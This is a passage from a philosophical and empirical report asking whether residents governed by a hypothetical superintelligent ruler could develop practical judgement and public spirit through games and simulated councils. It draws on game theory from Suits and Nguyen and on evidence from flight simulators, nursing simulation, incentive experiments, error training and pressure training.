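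C. Thi Nguyen builds on this in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). Some people play because they value winning, or what winning brings. Others, in what Nguyen calls *striving play*, take on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle and have no lasting interest in the win itself. In ordinary life people choose means to reach an end, whereas a striving player chooses an end for the experience of pursuing it. Such a player might refuse to read a strategy guide that would guarantee victory, then try as hard as possible to win.

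Nguyen's best evidence that people can sincerely pursue a goal for the sake of some other benefit is what he calls stupid games. In Twister, the fun comes from falling over, but falling on purpose ruins it, so players have to really try to stay up. As with Elster's by-products, players get the benefit only by aiming at something else, and the game works even though nobody hides this from them.

Elster's chess example supports the same reply. He says a serious activity must have "an independently defined goal", such as "beating the opposition". Checkmate is independently defined because the rules determine what counts as checkmate, whatever the players hope to get out of the game. But it doesn't matter to anyone outside the game. If trying to win at chess is serious enough to produce the benefits, then seriousness requires a definite goal and a sincere attempt to reach it, and both are possible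 in a staged arena. Elster says politics is on a par with chess in this respect, so it is hard for him to insist that politics alone needs real results.

He gets into this difficulty because he confuses a person's reason for taking up an activity with their aim while doing it. His elegant chess player is in bad faith only if the player stops trying to win. Someone who takes up a game for its elegance and then plays to win is an ordinary striving player. Similarly, residents could join a simulated council because it is good for them, then spend the next three hours thinking only about the budget.

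He could answer that a chess player can be proud of having played well, but the Chartists' self-respect came partly from having stood up for something that they and their neighbours deserved, and nobody can get that from a cause they know to be imaginary. This seems right, but it is narrower than his original claim, because it implies only that some benefits of politics depend on its having a real object, without identifying which ones.

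Games are also voluntary, which a civic programme might not be. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, points out that for Suits an activity people must engage in, for whatever reason, is not game-playing. People required to join a simulated council would be doing schoolwork. That can teach them something, but the evidence about how hard people try at games would not apply to them.

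If the ruler relies on volunteers instead, they won't be representative of the population. Elster argues, against demanding forms of political discussion, that the people who get past a high threshold for participation are disproportionately privileged, and that some of them take part because they want power. A civic game offers no power, so it might put off those people, but it would still tend to attract people who have free evenings and enjoy arguing about budgets, and to miss the others, whom Mill wanted to improve.

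The other condition is that the struggle has to be enjoyable in itself, or at least absorbing. Golfers enjoy the game as they play it. A person who joins a simulated council to have better judgement in ten years is likely to drop out early, as people who join a gym in January often do.

Suits's definition has the odd consequence that governing a town with real powers can count as a game. Suppose the ruler would mend any road perfectly on request, but the residents plan the repairs themselves because it gives them something to do. They are pursuing a goal by inefficient means, and they follow a self-imposed rule against asking the ruler because it makes the activity possible. That fits the definition quite well, even though the road is real and a badly filled pothole can injure a cyclist who never agreed to play. If the residents plan the repairs because they think it is their right, the definition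 no longer fits, so whether the planning is a game depends a good deal on how they see it.

### Which capacities a game can exercise

Suits thought that games might one day be the whole of life. In the utopia of *The Grasshopper*, supercomputers controlled by telepathy satisfy every need and wish, so people have nothing left to work for and play games instead. Nick Bostrom and John Danaher have since considered similar futures, which a later section discusses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philosophy of Sport*, Suits's claim that this would be the best possible existence has many supporters and many critics. One critic, Yorke, argues that the utopia requires a culture with no practical purposes at all. Because people today cannot imagine such a culture, he argues, they have no good reason to accept that its games would be the ideal way to live.

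He keeps a more modest theory from it, about what games do for those who play them. Yorke defines a person as having a capacity to do something if there are conditions under which they can do it, and as realising that capacity when they do it under those conditions. People therefore can't realise a capacity without the right circumstances. In a world without fungi, nobody could be a mycologist, although humans would still have the capacity to be one. Games can supply the circumstances a capacity needs, as when the rules of chess create occasions for a kind of foresight that few other activities require.

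Some games do this much better than others. Yorke borrows Thomas Hurka's idea that a good game balances difficulty against achievement. A game is punishing if nobody can overcome its obstacles and trivial if anybody can. Yorke mentions noughts and crosses, which a player masters by learning a single strategy, and slot machines, which demand even less. In *Self-Realization in Work and Politics*, Elster (1986) similarly observes in a note that noughts and crosses soon becomes boring and chess does not, because people keep developing only where the task suits their ability. He also gives the example of a street performer who juggles chain saws, as a reminder that people do not always realise themselves in socially useful ways.

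Difficulty also depends on the player, so the same game can be trivial for one person and very hard for another. This gives a staged activity an advantage over public life. A new councillor's first problem may be a bus timetable or a bankruptcy, and nobody can match it to the councillor's ability. A superintelligent ruler could fit each exercise to each resident and raise the difficulty as they improved.

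Games can surely exercise parts of practical judgement, such as planning, dividing scarce resources and guessing what opponents will do, but they are less suited to other parts. Elster describes people of good judgement as able to take account of vast and diffuse evidence without giving any element undue importance. Players of a game usually get their evidence in a tidy form. The rules also define success, and Nguyen sees this clarity as both an attraction and a danger, because people may come to expect it elsewhere. In the river town, the residents disagree about how many flooded houses are as bad as a patient who reaches the doctor too late. A designer who turns the dilemma into a scored game has to fix that number in advance, so the residents get no practice at settling it. A simulation without scores avoids this problem but lacks the definite goal that makes games so absorbing.

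Games are even worse at developing the habit of acting. Players act constantly, but because it is their turn, and on a problem that somebody has given them. Mill was concerned about people who see that the road is breaking up and wait for someone else to deal with it. A game could include unannounced problems and reward players for noticing them. Players would soon learn to look for such problems in the game, but they might still ignore a damaged road outside it.

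Suits's defence of games does little to show that staged self-government can educate. He values games because they bring out capacities that ordinary activities do not, and Yorke concludes that Suits wanted games designed for that purpose rather than replays of things people now do out of need. Mill's three capacities are ordinary ones, and a mock council that exercises them is a replay of politics, so the case for it depends on how well the replay works.

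Yorke tentatively suggests that playing good games could make us better people, but the support he offers is weak. He treats game design as a modest form of situationism, the psychological theory that a person's surroundings can have an overriding influence on how morally they act. If that theory is true, a well-designed game may well get people to behave decently while they play, but we should also expect them to behave differently once the game ends and their surroundings change.

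Yorke also works within perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in developing distinctively human capacities. He assumes that all such capacities are good in themselves, and grants that people often use the resulting skills for evil. He illustrates the view by picturing a person as a row of a hundred switches, where someone with eighty switched on is better off than someone with thirty. But a person with eighty switched on could still be entirely selfish, because counting switches does not measure public spirit, which concerns what people use their abilities for.

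### Public spirit where nobody outside is affected

Yorke's definition suggests a quick argument that games cannot develop public spirit at all. To realise this capacity, a person has to weigh other people's interests against their own and act on the result. This requires other people whose interests depend on the decision. A game whose results affect nobody outside it has no such people, so even a public-spirited player cannot realise the capacity by playing it.

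The argument overlooks the other people in a game. Teammates depend on one another, and a player who sulks or cheats spoils the game for everyone. Yorke notes Nguyen's view that games can morally transform competitive urges, and that good design is central to this. In a well-designed contest, each player benefits from an opponent who is trying hard to win. But the rules produce that benefit whether or not the players care about each other, much as a market is supposed to make self-interest serve the general good. And when players do come to care about each other, they are caring about people they have chosen to spend time with. A games club is smaller than a village, and Mill thought that even running a village might leave people with little sympathy for anyone outside it.

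A mock assembly has a better claim to educate than a contest does, because its members have to talk about the public good. On the view that Elster attributes to Habermas, nobody can openly argue in a public debate that the town should adopt a plan just because it suits the speaker. People therefore pay at least lip service to the common good, and after doing so enough they come to mean it. Elster compares this to Pascal's advice that someone who goes through the motions of religious faith will end up believing. If Elster is right that the mechanism works by repetition, it could also work in a staged assembly, where members spend many evenings defending the interests of imaginary farmers downstream.

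Elster himself has doubts about it. He says the claim is psychological and so needs evidence, and he worries that people might adopt the opinions merely to make what they think match what they say. He also observes that there are usually several ways to serve the common good, each with an added benefit for a particular group, and that the group tends to find sincere-sounding reasons for the one that benefits it. In a real assembly, a shop owner on the low streets decides that the flood wall is best for everybody, and her neighbours point out that it would protect her shop. She may learn something about herself from that. In a staged assembly she has no shop to protect, so she can be fair to the farmers downstream without giving anything up, and she gets no practice at being fair when she has something to lose.

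People feel for fictional characters, and a simulation of their own town could make them feel a good deal. It might show a resident for the first time what a flood would do to the old people's home. Public spirit needs this kind of imagination, since nobody can weigh an interest they have never thought of. Public spirit also needs a willingness to give something up, which cannot be tested and probably cannot be trained in a setting where people have nothing real to lose.

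A designer could fix this fairly easily by giving the assembly a real decision to make. The members of the mock assembly might each put in a day's wages and decide together which families in the next town should get the money. They would then have an interest of their own to weigh against other people's, and somebody outside the room would notice what they decided. But the assembly would then be a low-stakes arena, because its problem would no longer be invented.

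## What simulators teach that carries over to real work

Student pilots and nurses do part of their training on simulators and dummies, and researchers have spent decades measuring how well they then fly aeroplanes and look after patients. These studies are the best evidence for staged practice. Because they measure skill, they are mainly relevant to practical judgement, one of Mill's three capacities.

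Simulator training should be judged by how well it transfers to the real task. A better score on the simulator doesn't show this, because it may only mean that the trainee has got used to the simulator. Transfer can even be negative, with training making people worse at the real task. If simulated floods in the river town always came with two days' warning, the residents might learn to wait for a warning that doesn't come before a real flood.

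### Hours saved in the aeroplane

Transfer is unusually easy to measure in flight training, because instructors log every hour and an examiner decides when the student is good enough. The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

(hours in the aircraft needed without the simulator − hours needed with it) ÷ hours spent in the simulator

A ratio of 1 means that each simulator hour saves an hour of flying. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured this ratio for beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer, the Link GAT-1, alongside lessons in a small plane, the Piper Cherokee, and compared how many hours each group had flown by the time its members passed the final flight check.

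| Hours in the trainer | Average hours in the aeroplane | Flying hours saved | Saved per trainer hour | Saved per trainer hour since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

For three hours in the trainer, the ratio is (45.42 − 40.26) ÷ 3, or 1.72. An hour on the ground can save more than an hour in the air, presumably because a student who botches a manoeuvre on the ground can try it again at once. For eleven hours the ratio is only 0.68, and that average overstates what the later hours saved. Going from seven hours to eleven saved about ten minutes of flying for each extra hour in the trainer.

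The ratio falls because a trainer can only teach what it has in common with the aeroplane, and students learn most of that early. After that, they are practising things they can already do, and they have to learn the rest in the aeroplane. The amount of flying a trainer could save is also limited. Povenmire and Roscoe estimate that it takes about 25 hours in the aeroplane just to introduce a student to everything in the test. So the trainer could save at most about 20 of the 45 hours, and a student who spent 100 hours in it could not have a ratio above about 0.2.

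In the experiment, an hour in the trainer cost $16 with an instructor, compared with $22 in the Cherokee, so another trainer hour paid for itself if it saved at least 0.73 of an hour in the air. The saving fell below that level between the fourth and fifth trainer hours. A superintelligent ruler could presumably run simulations for almost nothing, but the residents' time would be limited, so total training time would still matter. Students with three trainer hours needed about 43 hours of training in all, counting both trainer and flight time. Those with eleven needed about 49, which is more than the students who never used the trainer.

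The exact figures are uncertain. The averages include only the 46 of 65 students who passed, and the pass rate was 93 per cent in the three-hour group but 59 per cent in the eleven-hour group. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. A second measure, based on each student's learning curve, gave almost the same average savings, but the students varied so much that the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

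The trainer also seems to have saved more flying time when it was new. In a 1969 experiment, 11 hours in the same model saved 11 hours of flying, compared with about 7 in 1972. This could be chance too, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors had lost their enthusiasm for a trainer that kept breaking down. They also noticed that instructors in the autumn kept the trainer for days when the weather was too bad to fly, rather than using it when it would teach the most.

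In *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, Rantanen and Talleur later reviewed 19 transfer studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use the trainers. But the results generally showed large savings at first and small ones later, as one would expect wherever practice covers only part of a job. If governing a town is at all similar, the first few evenings in a simulator would provide most of the benefit, and ten years of monthly sessions would be mostly wasted unless the exercises kept changing.

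### Nurses who trained half the time on simulations

Nursing is closer to public life than flying is, because nurses have to notice problems, set priorities and talk to frightened people, while a pilot's skill is largely in handling a machine. The largest experiment comes from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, whose members had to decide how much simulation American nursing schools could use in place of time with patients.

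*The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 847 new students at ten nursing schools to three groups. One group had ordinary clinical training, with at most 10 per cent of the hours in simulation. In the other two, simulation replaced 25 or 50 per cent of the clinical hours throughout the two-year programme. The simulations used computerised manikins, actors and role play. Typically, two students played nurses, another played a relative and the rest watched. Afterwards, a trained member of staff led a structured discussion of what had happened.

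At the end, 666 students had completed the study, and the three groups were nearly indistinguishable:

| Outcome | Ordinary training | 25% simulation | 50% simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test of nursing knowledge | 69.1% | 69.5% | 70.1% |
| Passed the licensing exam first time | 88.4% | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Instructors' overall rating, out of 10 | 8.20 | 8.29 | 8.34 |
| Managers' overall rating after six months at work, out of 10 | 8.60 | 8.37 | 8.55 |

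None of these differences was statistically significant. The last row is the most impressive, because by then the graduates were looking after real patients for a living. The simulation students also had surprisingly little hands-on practice in their simulations. They often played the nurse only once in a simulation day, for 15 to 30 minutes, and spent the rest of it observing.

The study has several weaknesses. The instructors and managers were not blinded to which group a student had been in. The managers got their questionnaires from the graduates, and weak graduates may not have passed them on. Only 242 usable replies came back at six months. About 19 per cent of the students in the 50 per cent group withdrew or were withdrawn from the study, twice the rate in the ordinary group, so those who remained may have been the ones simulation suited. The schools had also volunteered, and they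 had good laboratories and specially trained staff. I would not expect simulation to work as well without such equipment and staff.

Still, if simulation were a bad substitute, at least one of these measurements would probably have shown it. The study's main limitation as evidence about staged practice is that every group spent at least half of its clinical hours with real patients, so it didn't test what happens to nurses who train on simulations alone.

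After six months at work, the graduates who had the most simulation rated their own readiness at 7.76 out of 10, against about 7.4 in each of the other groups. The difference was statistically significant, but their managers didn't see it. So the extra simulation may have made people more confident without making them better at their jobs.

The other result concerns charge nurses, who run a ward during a shift. Within six months, 21 per cent of the graduates with ordinary training had taken on this responsibility, compared with 13 per cent of the 25 per cent group and 5 per cent of the 50 per cent group, a difference that was also statistically significant. Of everything the study measured, this comes closest to taking charge of other people's affairs, and it was less common among graduates who had trained with more simulation. But employers decide who runs a shift, and Hayden and colleagues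 could not control for differences between workplaces. With this many comparisons, a few will also look significant by chance. The result is worth testing again, but it is not good evidence that simulation makes people passive.

### Better than nothing, and better than other teaching

Hundreds of smaller studies have examined simulation in medicine, and nearly all are favourable. How favourable they are depends a good deal on what the researchers compared simulation with and where they tested the trainees.

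*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies covering about 35,000 trainees. All the studies compared simulation with no training, but two-thirds did so only by comparing the same people before and after the training. The review gives its results in standard deviations, and a benefit of half a standard deviation would put the average trained person ahead of roughly 69 per cent of untrained people.

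The benefit was a little over one standard deviation for skills in a test setting, which is very large. It was about 0.8 for how trainees behaved with real patients, and 0.5 for patient outcomes, such as whether a procedure worked or caused complications. In the 14 randomised trials that measured patient outcomes, the benefit for patients was 0.37.

So the benefit seems to shrink as the test becomes less like the simulator. The comparison is imperfect, because different studies measured different outcomes, and what happens to a patient depends on much besides one person's training. The largest figures are also the least informative about transfer, because most studies tested skills on the same simulator the trainees had practised on. Of 426 measurements of how well trainees carried out a task, only 58 used a different kind of simulation.

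Beating no training is a low standard, since two hours of almost any sensible teaching should do it. Cook and colleagues themselves question whether more studies comparing simulation with no training are needed. *Comparative effectiveness of technology-enhanced simulation versus other instructional methods* (Cook, Brydges and colleagues, 2012), a second review by largely the same team, combined 92 studies that compared simulation with other kinds of teaching.

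Here the advantage was much smaller, at 0.30 for knowledge and 0.38 for carrying out a task. The estimate for effects on patients was 0.36, but it came from only nine studies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from slightly below zero to 0.78. The intervals for behaviour with patients also included zero. Simulation probably does teach practical skills better than other instruction, as one would expect when the alternative to stitching a rubber wound is a lecture, but the evidence that patients benefit more is weak.

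A ruler willing to generalise this far should therefore choose a simulated council over a course of lectures on local government. But these reviews do not compare simulation with real responsibility. Only the nursing study comes close, and it compares different mixtures of the two.

### Looking real and working like the real thing

A simulation's physical and functional fidelity can differ. A manikin that breathes and sweats has high physical fidelity, but a trainee who only watches it faces none of the problems of treating a patient.

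Medical schools have spent a lot of money making simulators physically realistic, but the realism seems to add little to what trainees learn. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) found 24 studies that compared elaborate simulators with simple ones for teaching trainees to listen to hearts and lungs, perform surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as a cardiac arrest. Both kinds were better than no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the elaborate simulators, and the average difference was only 1 to 2 per cent.

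A likely explanation is that trainees have to make the same decisions with both kinds. The leader of a resuscitation team has to notice that the heart has stopped, give orders in the right sequence and keep track of the time, even when the patient is a plain plastic torso. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* recommends dropping the word fidelity and referring instead to physical resemblance and "functional task alignment", which is how closely the simulator works like the situation in which people will use the skill. It advises teachers to pay more attention to the second. Fidelity does seem hard to judge. Cook and colleagues planned to record the fidelity of the simulators in their 2011 review, but gave up because they could not classify it reliably.

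However, *Technology-enhanced simulation and pediatric education*, a review of training in the care of children, found small to moderate benefits from greater physical realism, between 0.31 and 0.70 standard deviations. Perhaps realism matters more when the difficulty is physical, as in finding a vein in a baby's arm, than when the task is a decision, such as choosing between a flood wall and a clinic.

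But even a small mismatch between the practice and the real task may matter. In their 2011 review, Cook and colleagues mention two studies in which trainees practised one procedure and were tested on another, such as removing a gallbladder and then an appendix. They suggest this may be why simulation did worse than no training in those studies. If skill doesn't reliably carry over from one abdominal operation to another, a game about sea defences seems unlikely to prepare a town to close a school.

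Other people are probably the hardest thing for a designer to reproduce. Much of a councillor's work is hearing objections, finding out what somebody really wants, and telling a resident that the answer is no. The large reviews contain little about practising such conversations. The 2011 review excluded training with actors as patients or with virtual patients on ordinary computers, and only 33 of its 609 studies were about communication and teamwork.

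Language models make this sort of practice easy to arrange, since a resident can rehearse with a simulated angry shopkeeper at any hour. The evidence for it should meet the same standard as the evidence for manikins. Getting better at calming a simulated shopkeeper doesn't show that a resident can calm a real one, so a good trial would test residents on a real person who had no part in the training. It would also compare them with people who had practised in some other way, such as with a friend. If the simulated shopkeeper gives in more easily than real ones do, residents may learn a habit that fails at the first real meeting.

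### When nobody can mark the answer

Flying and nursing also give people accurate and reliable feedback on how they are doing, which politics mostly lacks. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) explains that the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning setting "kind" when it provides such feedback and "wicked" when the feedback is missing or biased. One of Hogarth's examples of a kind setting is weather forecasting. Forecasters know a lot about how weather develops, have plenty of current data, and soon find out whether it rained.

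Learning to fly is kind in this sense, because a student who lands badly knows it at once and everybody agrees on what a good landing is. The Illinois instructors scored ten standard manoeuvres by how far the student strayed from the correct values, and two observers on the same flight would largely agree. Calculating the transfer effectiveness ratio requires a standard like that, because the ratio is based on the hours people need to reach it. A ratio for self-government would require something like a final flight check for councillors, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing one without taking political sides.

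Governing the river town is wicked because the results come late and depend heavily on luck. Suppose the river has a 2 per cent chance of flooding in any year. If the town builds the clinic instead of the wall, it still has about a two in three chance of going twenty years without a flood (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Most towns that made this choice would conclude that they had been right, but they would have learned almost nothing about whether they were. A town unlucky enough to flood in its second spring would conclude the opposite.

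This is a good argument for simulation. Where real experience is a slow and misleading teacher, people could learn more from a model. The ruler could show the residents a thousand versions of the next twenty years in an afternoon, and they would see a flood in about a third of them. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019), an engineer's essay inspired by the same distinction, concludes that "we must build kind systems", and a simulation of this sort would be one. Mill's parish officer had nothing like it, and may have served for thirty years without discovering which of his decisions were mistakes.

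The other reason is that the residents disagree about how to weigh flooded houses against late patients, and a faster model would not settle that disagreement. A pilot and an examiner both want the aeroplane to land safely, but an examiner in the town would have a personal stake in the decision, such as a house on the low streets or a sick mother.

Simulation is therefore most likely to help with the parts of governing that have known standards, such as reading a budget, spotting an impossible estimate from a contractor, understanding what a 2 per cent risk means, and running an evacuation, which is much like running a resuscitation. These skills are part of practical judgement, and many elected councillors are bad at them. The evidence from aviation and medicine gives good reason to think people could learn them on a simulator and use them afterwards.

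The evidence on simulators gives much less reason to think that people would learn to judge well between competing interests. They might also come to overrate themselves, as the nurses with the most simulation may have done. Real work seems to have made the nurses more modest, since even after six months on the job, graduates in all three groups rated their own clinical knowledge lower than they had just before graduating. Council members who became overconfident in a simulator might not find this out until a real flood, which could be a generation away.

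The trainees also had an obvious reason outside the simulator to take the practice seriously. The student pilots were already flying the real aeroplane every week, and the nursing students went back and forth between manikins and patients. Trainers can make a simulation more stressful, but that doesn't give trainees a real task to prepare for. Nobody in these studies was training for a job they would never do, but most residents would be if the ruler kept every important decision for itself.

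## What real consequences add to learning

The trainees in the simulator studies all had real work ahead of them, so those studies cannot isolate what real work adds. Experimenters get closer by giving two groups the same task and attaching real gains or losses to only one group's results. Using money for this mostly changes the stakes and leaves the other components of responsibility unchanged.

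Higher stakes might make people try harder without making them more accurate, or help them stay calm in a crisis but discourage them from trying anything new. They might also change how people treat each other.

### Effort and accuracy

Economists who run experiments usually pay people according to how well they do, on the assumption that money makes them think harder. Psychologists more often assume that volunteers already want to do well. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies in which participants could earn nothing, a little or a lot by performing well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. On many tasks it helped, and on a few it did harm, as some examples from the review illustrate:

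| Task | Little or no reward for doing well | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling 28 accounting safeguards | 9.8 recalled | 12.0 recalled |
| Recognising the same safeguards on a new list | 15.8 recognised | 16.3 recognised |
| Remembering which noun went with which digit | 18% right | 55% right |
| Repeating four digits, adding 0 or 1 to each | 88% right | No better |
| Predicting which students won honours, with the help of a formula | 66% right | 63% right |

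Pay tends to help when a task mainly needs attention. People who earned money for each safeguard they remembered worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee, and they recalled more. The extra work barely improved recognition, which depends less on effort. In the task with four digits, people's pupils widened more when more money was at stake, a physical sign of effort, but people were already getting most answers right and did not improve. Other problems are too hard for effort to help. Playing for real money did not improve people's bids for an imaginary company in a notoriously difficult puzzle.

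The honours task is the most interesting for self-government because people seem to have tried too hard. The researchers gave them a simple formula, told them it was right 70 per cent of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. People who earned ten cents for each correct prediction tended to drop the formula in favour of their own judgement, and did slightly worse than those with nothing to gain, who mostly used it. Residents with houses on the low streets might likewise ignore a dull but reliable flood forecast because they care so much about the river.

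In one of the studies, committees of five had to agree on a policy, represented as a point on a plane, and each member earned more the closer the result was to their own preferred point. Raising the reward from a few cents per unit of distance to between one and three dollars hardly changed the average result, but the results varied much less from one committee to another. Camerer and Hogarth found this pattern repeatedly, and suggest that pay reduces extreme answers from people who are not really thinking. That could matter a lot in a town assembly, where a few careless members can swing a close vote.

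Whether there is a reward seems to matter more than its size. Adding a small reward where there was none changed average behaviour more often than replacing a small reward with a large one. This is mildly encouraging for low-stakes self-government, since it suggests that a modest real consequence may produce most of the extra effort.

Experience can also partly substitute for pay. Camerer and Hogarth guess that one earlier session at a task improves performance about as much as doubling or tripling the reward, and some of the studies imply a much larger effect. A ruler that wanted better decisions from the town might therefore achieve more by holding a practice evening than by raising the stakes. But as with simulators, the practice would have to resemble the decision closely. In one auction experiment, groups of three bidders gradually learned not to overbid. When the groups grew to six,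 people should have bid even lower, but they bid higher, apparently because they had learned a habit that suited three bidders without learning the reason for it.

Camerer and Hogarth describe their sample as opportunistic and invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay. The review also covers a narrow range of stakes. Nearly all the rewards were private gains, because university ethics committees object to experiments that leave people worse off. In the river town, by contrast, the stakes are largely losses, and many fall on people other than the voter.

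On this evidence, real stakes mainly make people try harder. The extra effort improves practical judgement when people already know how to use it. Otherwise, it may make no difference or lead them to overrule better advice.

### Room to make mistakes

These experiments mostly measured how well people did while the reward was on offer rather than how much they learned. A learner who is trying things out may do badly today but do better next month as a result.

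Error management training is designed to use mistakes in this way. Trainees get a little basic information and some difficult tasks, and have to work out the rest themselves. The trainer tells them to expect mistakes and welcomes each one with remarks such as "You have made an error? Great!" In *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese (2008) combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants in total, that compared this method with either step-by-step instruction or exploration where nobody encouraged mistakes.

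On average, error training was better by 0.44 standard deviations, which puts its average trainee ahead of about two-thirds of those trained without it. There was no significant difference during training, and the advantage appeared only afterwards. It was 0.20 on later tests that resembled the training tasks and 0.80 on tests that required trainees to find a new kind of solution. In an earlier experiment, *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, Keith and Frese found that the method works partly by teaching people to control their frustration and to stop and think about what went wrong.

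Staged arenas, where mistakes do little harm, are a good place to practise handling unfamiliar problems, which is close to what Mill means by practical judgement. A real council cannot welcome its mistakes as freely, at least not in front of residents whose homes have flooded because of them.

However, the studies varied what the trainer said about mistakes, not the consequences of making them, which were minor in both groups. Error training had an advantage of only 0.19 over exploration alone, which is the fairest comparison for testing the encouragement. People probably find such encouragement easier to believe when mistakes have minor consequences, but Keith and Frese did not test this.

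The subject matter is also remote from politics. Of the 24 studies, 21 taught people to use software or search databases, and the other three used decision-making tasks on a computer. In one decision task, people told to avoid errors did better than those given error training, by half a standard deviation. In a database task where beginners could not easily tell a good search from a bad one, people taught step by step did better by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Feedback on governing a town is usually even less clear. Across all the studies, error training had a clear advantage only where the task gave clear feedback, though the difference between tasks with clear and unclear feedback fell just short of statistical significance.

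People may not need to make mistakes themselves to learn from them. Keith and Frese describe an experiment in which trainee firefighters discussed stories based on real incidents. Those whose stories included errors by the officer in charge later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who had heard only success stories. Residents of a town could similarly study mistakes that had real consequences for other towns.

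More direct evidence about stakes comes from research on quizzes. Psychologists have known for over a century that recalling something improves later memory of it (Kubik et al., 2021), so quizzes help people learn as well as measuring what they know. In *Retrieval (Sometimes) Enhances Learning*, Hinze and Rapp (2014) ran two experiments to test whether pressure interferes with this benefit. One group took high-stakes quizzes, another took low-stakes quizzes, and a third reread the material. The two quiz groups scored equally well on the quizzes, but on the final test the low-stakes group did better than both other groups, while the high-stakes group did no better than the group that reread.

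So the pressure reduced how much people learned without reducing how well they did at the time. Anyone judging by the quiz scores would have missed this loss, and a ruler that judged its town assemblies by the quality of each evening's decisions could miss a similar one. However, the experiments tested people's memory and comprehension of what they had read, which is a small part of governing. Higher stakes also don't always make people cautious. Camerer and Hogarth mention a forecasting task in which heavy penalties for inaccuracy led people to experiment more, which lowered their scores.

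### Practising under pressure

Real responsibility can be frightening, and people who have only practised in calm conditions may be unable to cope when the consequences are real. Trainers in sport and policing try to prevent this by adding pressure to practice. They offer prizes, have coaches watch and judge, or make the losers clean the changing room. Police officers practise shooting at an opponent who fires back with soap bullets.

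*Pressure Training for Performance Domains* (Low, Sandercock and colleagues, 2020) combined 14 studies of pressure training, ten from sport and four from law enforcement, with 394 participants. In each study, one group practised a skill under pressure and another practised it without pressure, and both then took a test under pressure. The groups that trained under pressure did better by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. Without one study of police trainees that had an unusually large effect, the difference was 0.67, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.94 (the abstract gives a higher upper limit). At that size, the average person with pressure training still does better than about three-quarters of those who trained without it. In a golf experiment with a typical effect, the pressure-trained group sank about two and a half more putts out of 25.

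Extra practice does not explain the difference, because the comparison groups generally practised the skill too. In a study of darts players, both groups were anxious during the final test and both tried harder, but only those who had trained under pressure performed better as a result. They seem to have learned to throw well while still anxious. They also had to throw during the pressure, since players who experienced it without practising got worse in the test.

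An earlier review, *The Effects of Coping Interventions on Ability to Perform Under Pressure* (Kent, Devonport and colleagues, 2018), supports the same conclusion. The five interventions it covered that simulated pressure all helped, while workshops and techniques for managing emotions had mixed results.

Training under invented pressure therefore helped people perform under invented pressure. It is much less certain that it prepares them for real pressure, because the tests used the same sources of pressure as the training. Low and colleagues found only one study that retested people weeks or months later, and none that tested whether practising one skill under pressure helps with another. The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a two-year programme for elite young cricketers, who later outperformed a comparison group in competition. But the researchers measured overall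 performance rather than performance at tense moments, and the programme also taught mental skills.

Although the opponents and hostages were make-believe, the prize money, the dirty changing room and the coach's opinion were real. In this report's terms, the trainers added minor real consequences to a staged arena. The most common, used in eight of the 14 studies, was having someone judge the performance. This loosely resembles answerability, and a ruler could easily add it to a simulated council by having the members defend their budget in front of neighbours. Many of the studies combined several kinds of pressure, so Low and colleagues could not tell which kind helped most.

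Composure is useful to a town mainly in emergencies and at angry meetings. Practising for these seems worthwhile, even though nobody has shown that what works for golf putting also works for telling a hall full of people that the clinic will close. It would take some organising, and Low, Stoker and colleagues say in *Pressure Training*, a later guide for coaches, that the method can be hard to use in practice.

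These results differ from those of the quiz experiments, in which pressure got in the way of learning, probably because the studies measured different things. Hinze and Rapp tested what people had understood and remembered, while the pressure studies tested whether people could use a skill when they were nervous. Low and colleagues found that beginners benefited from pressure training about as much as experienced performers, and suggest introducing some pressure early rather than only after a calm start.

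### Imagined and real choices about harm

In the many decisions that have no correct answer, real stakes can change what people choose without changing how well they think. Camerer and Hogarth report that when one person divides a sum of money with another, they usually keep substantially more if the money is real. In one shopping experiment, 31 per cent of people said they would buy the item on offer, and 9 per cent bought it. When their answers have no consequences, people seem to describe themselves as somewhat nicer and freer with their money than they are.

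In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) looked for the same gap in choices about hurting somebody. They gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them that a person in a nearby room was about to receive twenty electric shocks. For each shock, the participant could pay £1 to cancel it, pay less to weaken it, or pay nothing and leave it at full strength. Participants had met the other person and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched a hand react on a video link. At the end, a random draw multiplied their remaining money by up to ten, so they could take home as much as £200. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

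People who faced the real choice kept an average of £12.52, about eight times the £1.53 that people who only imagined it said they would keep. Everyone who faced the real choice kept some money at the other person's expense, but only 7 per cent of those who imagined it said they would. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less when the choice was real.

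The difference is too large to dismiss, but some of it may come from how the researchers asked the question. In the written version, participants faced a stark choice between keeping the money and sparing the other volunteer. In the real version, participants had twenty chances to compromise and paid about 37p a shock on average, which may have felt fairly generous. In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gradually added detail to the imagined version, and people's answers came closer to what others had done in reality. A detailed simulation of the river town might therefore predict residents' behaviour more accurately than a bare question would.

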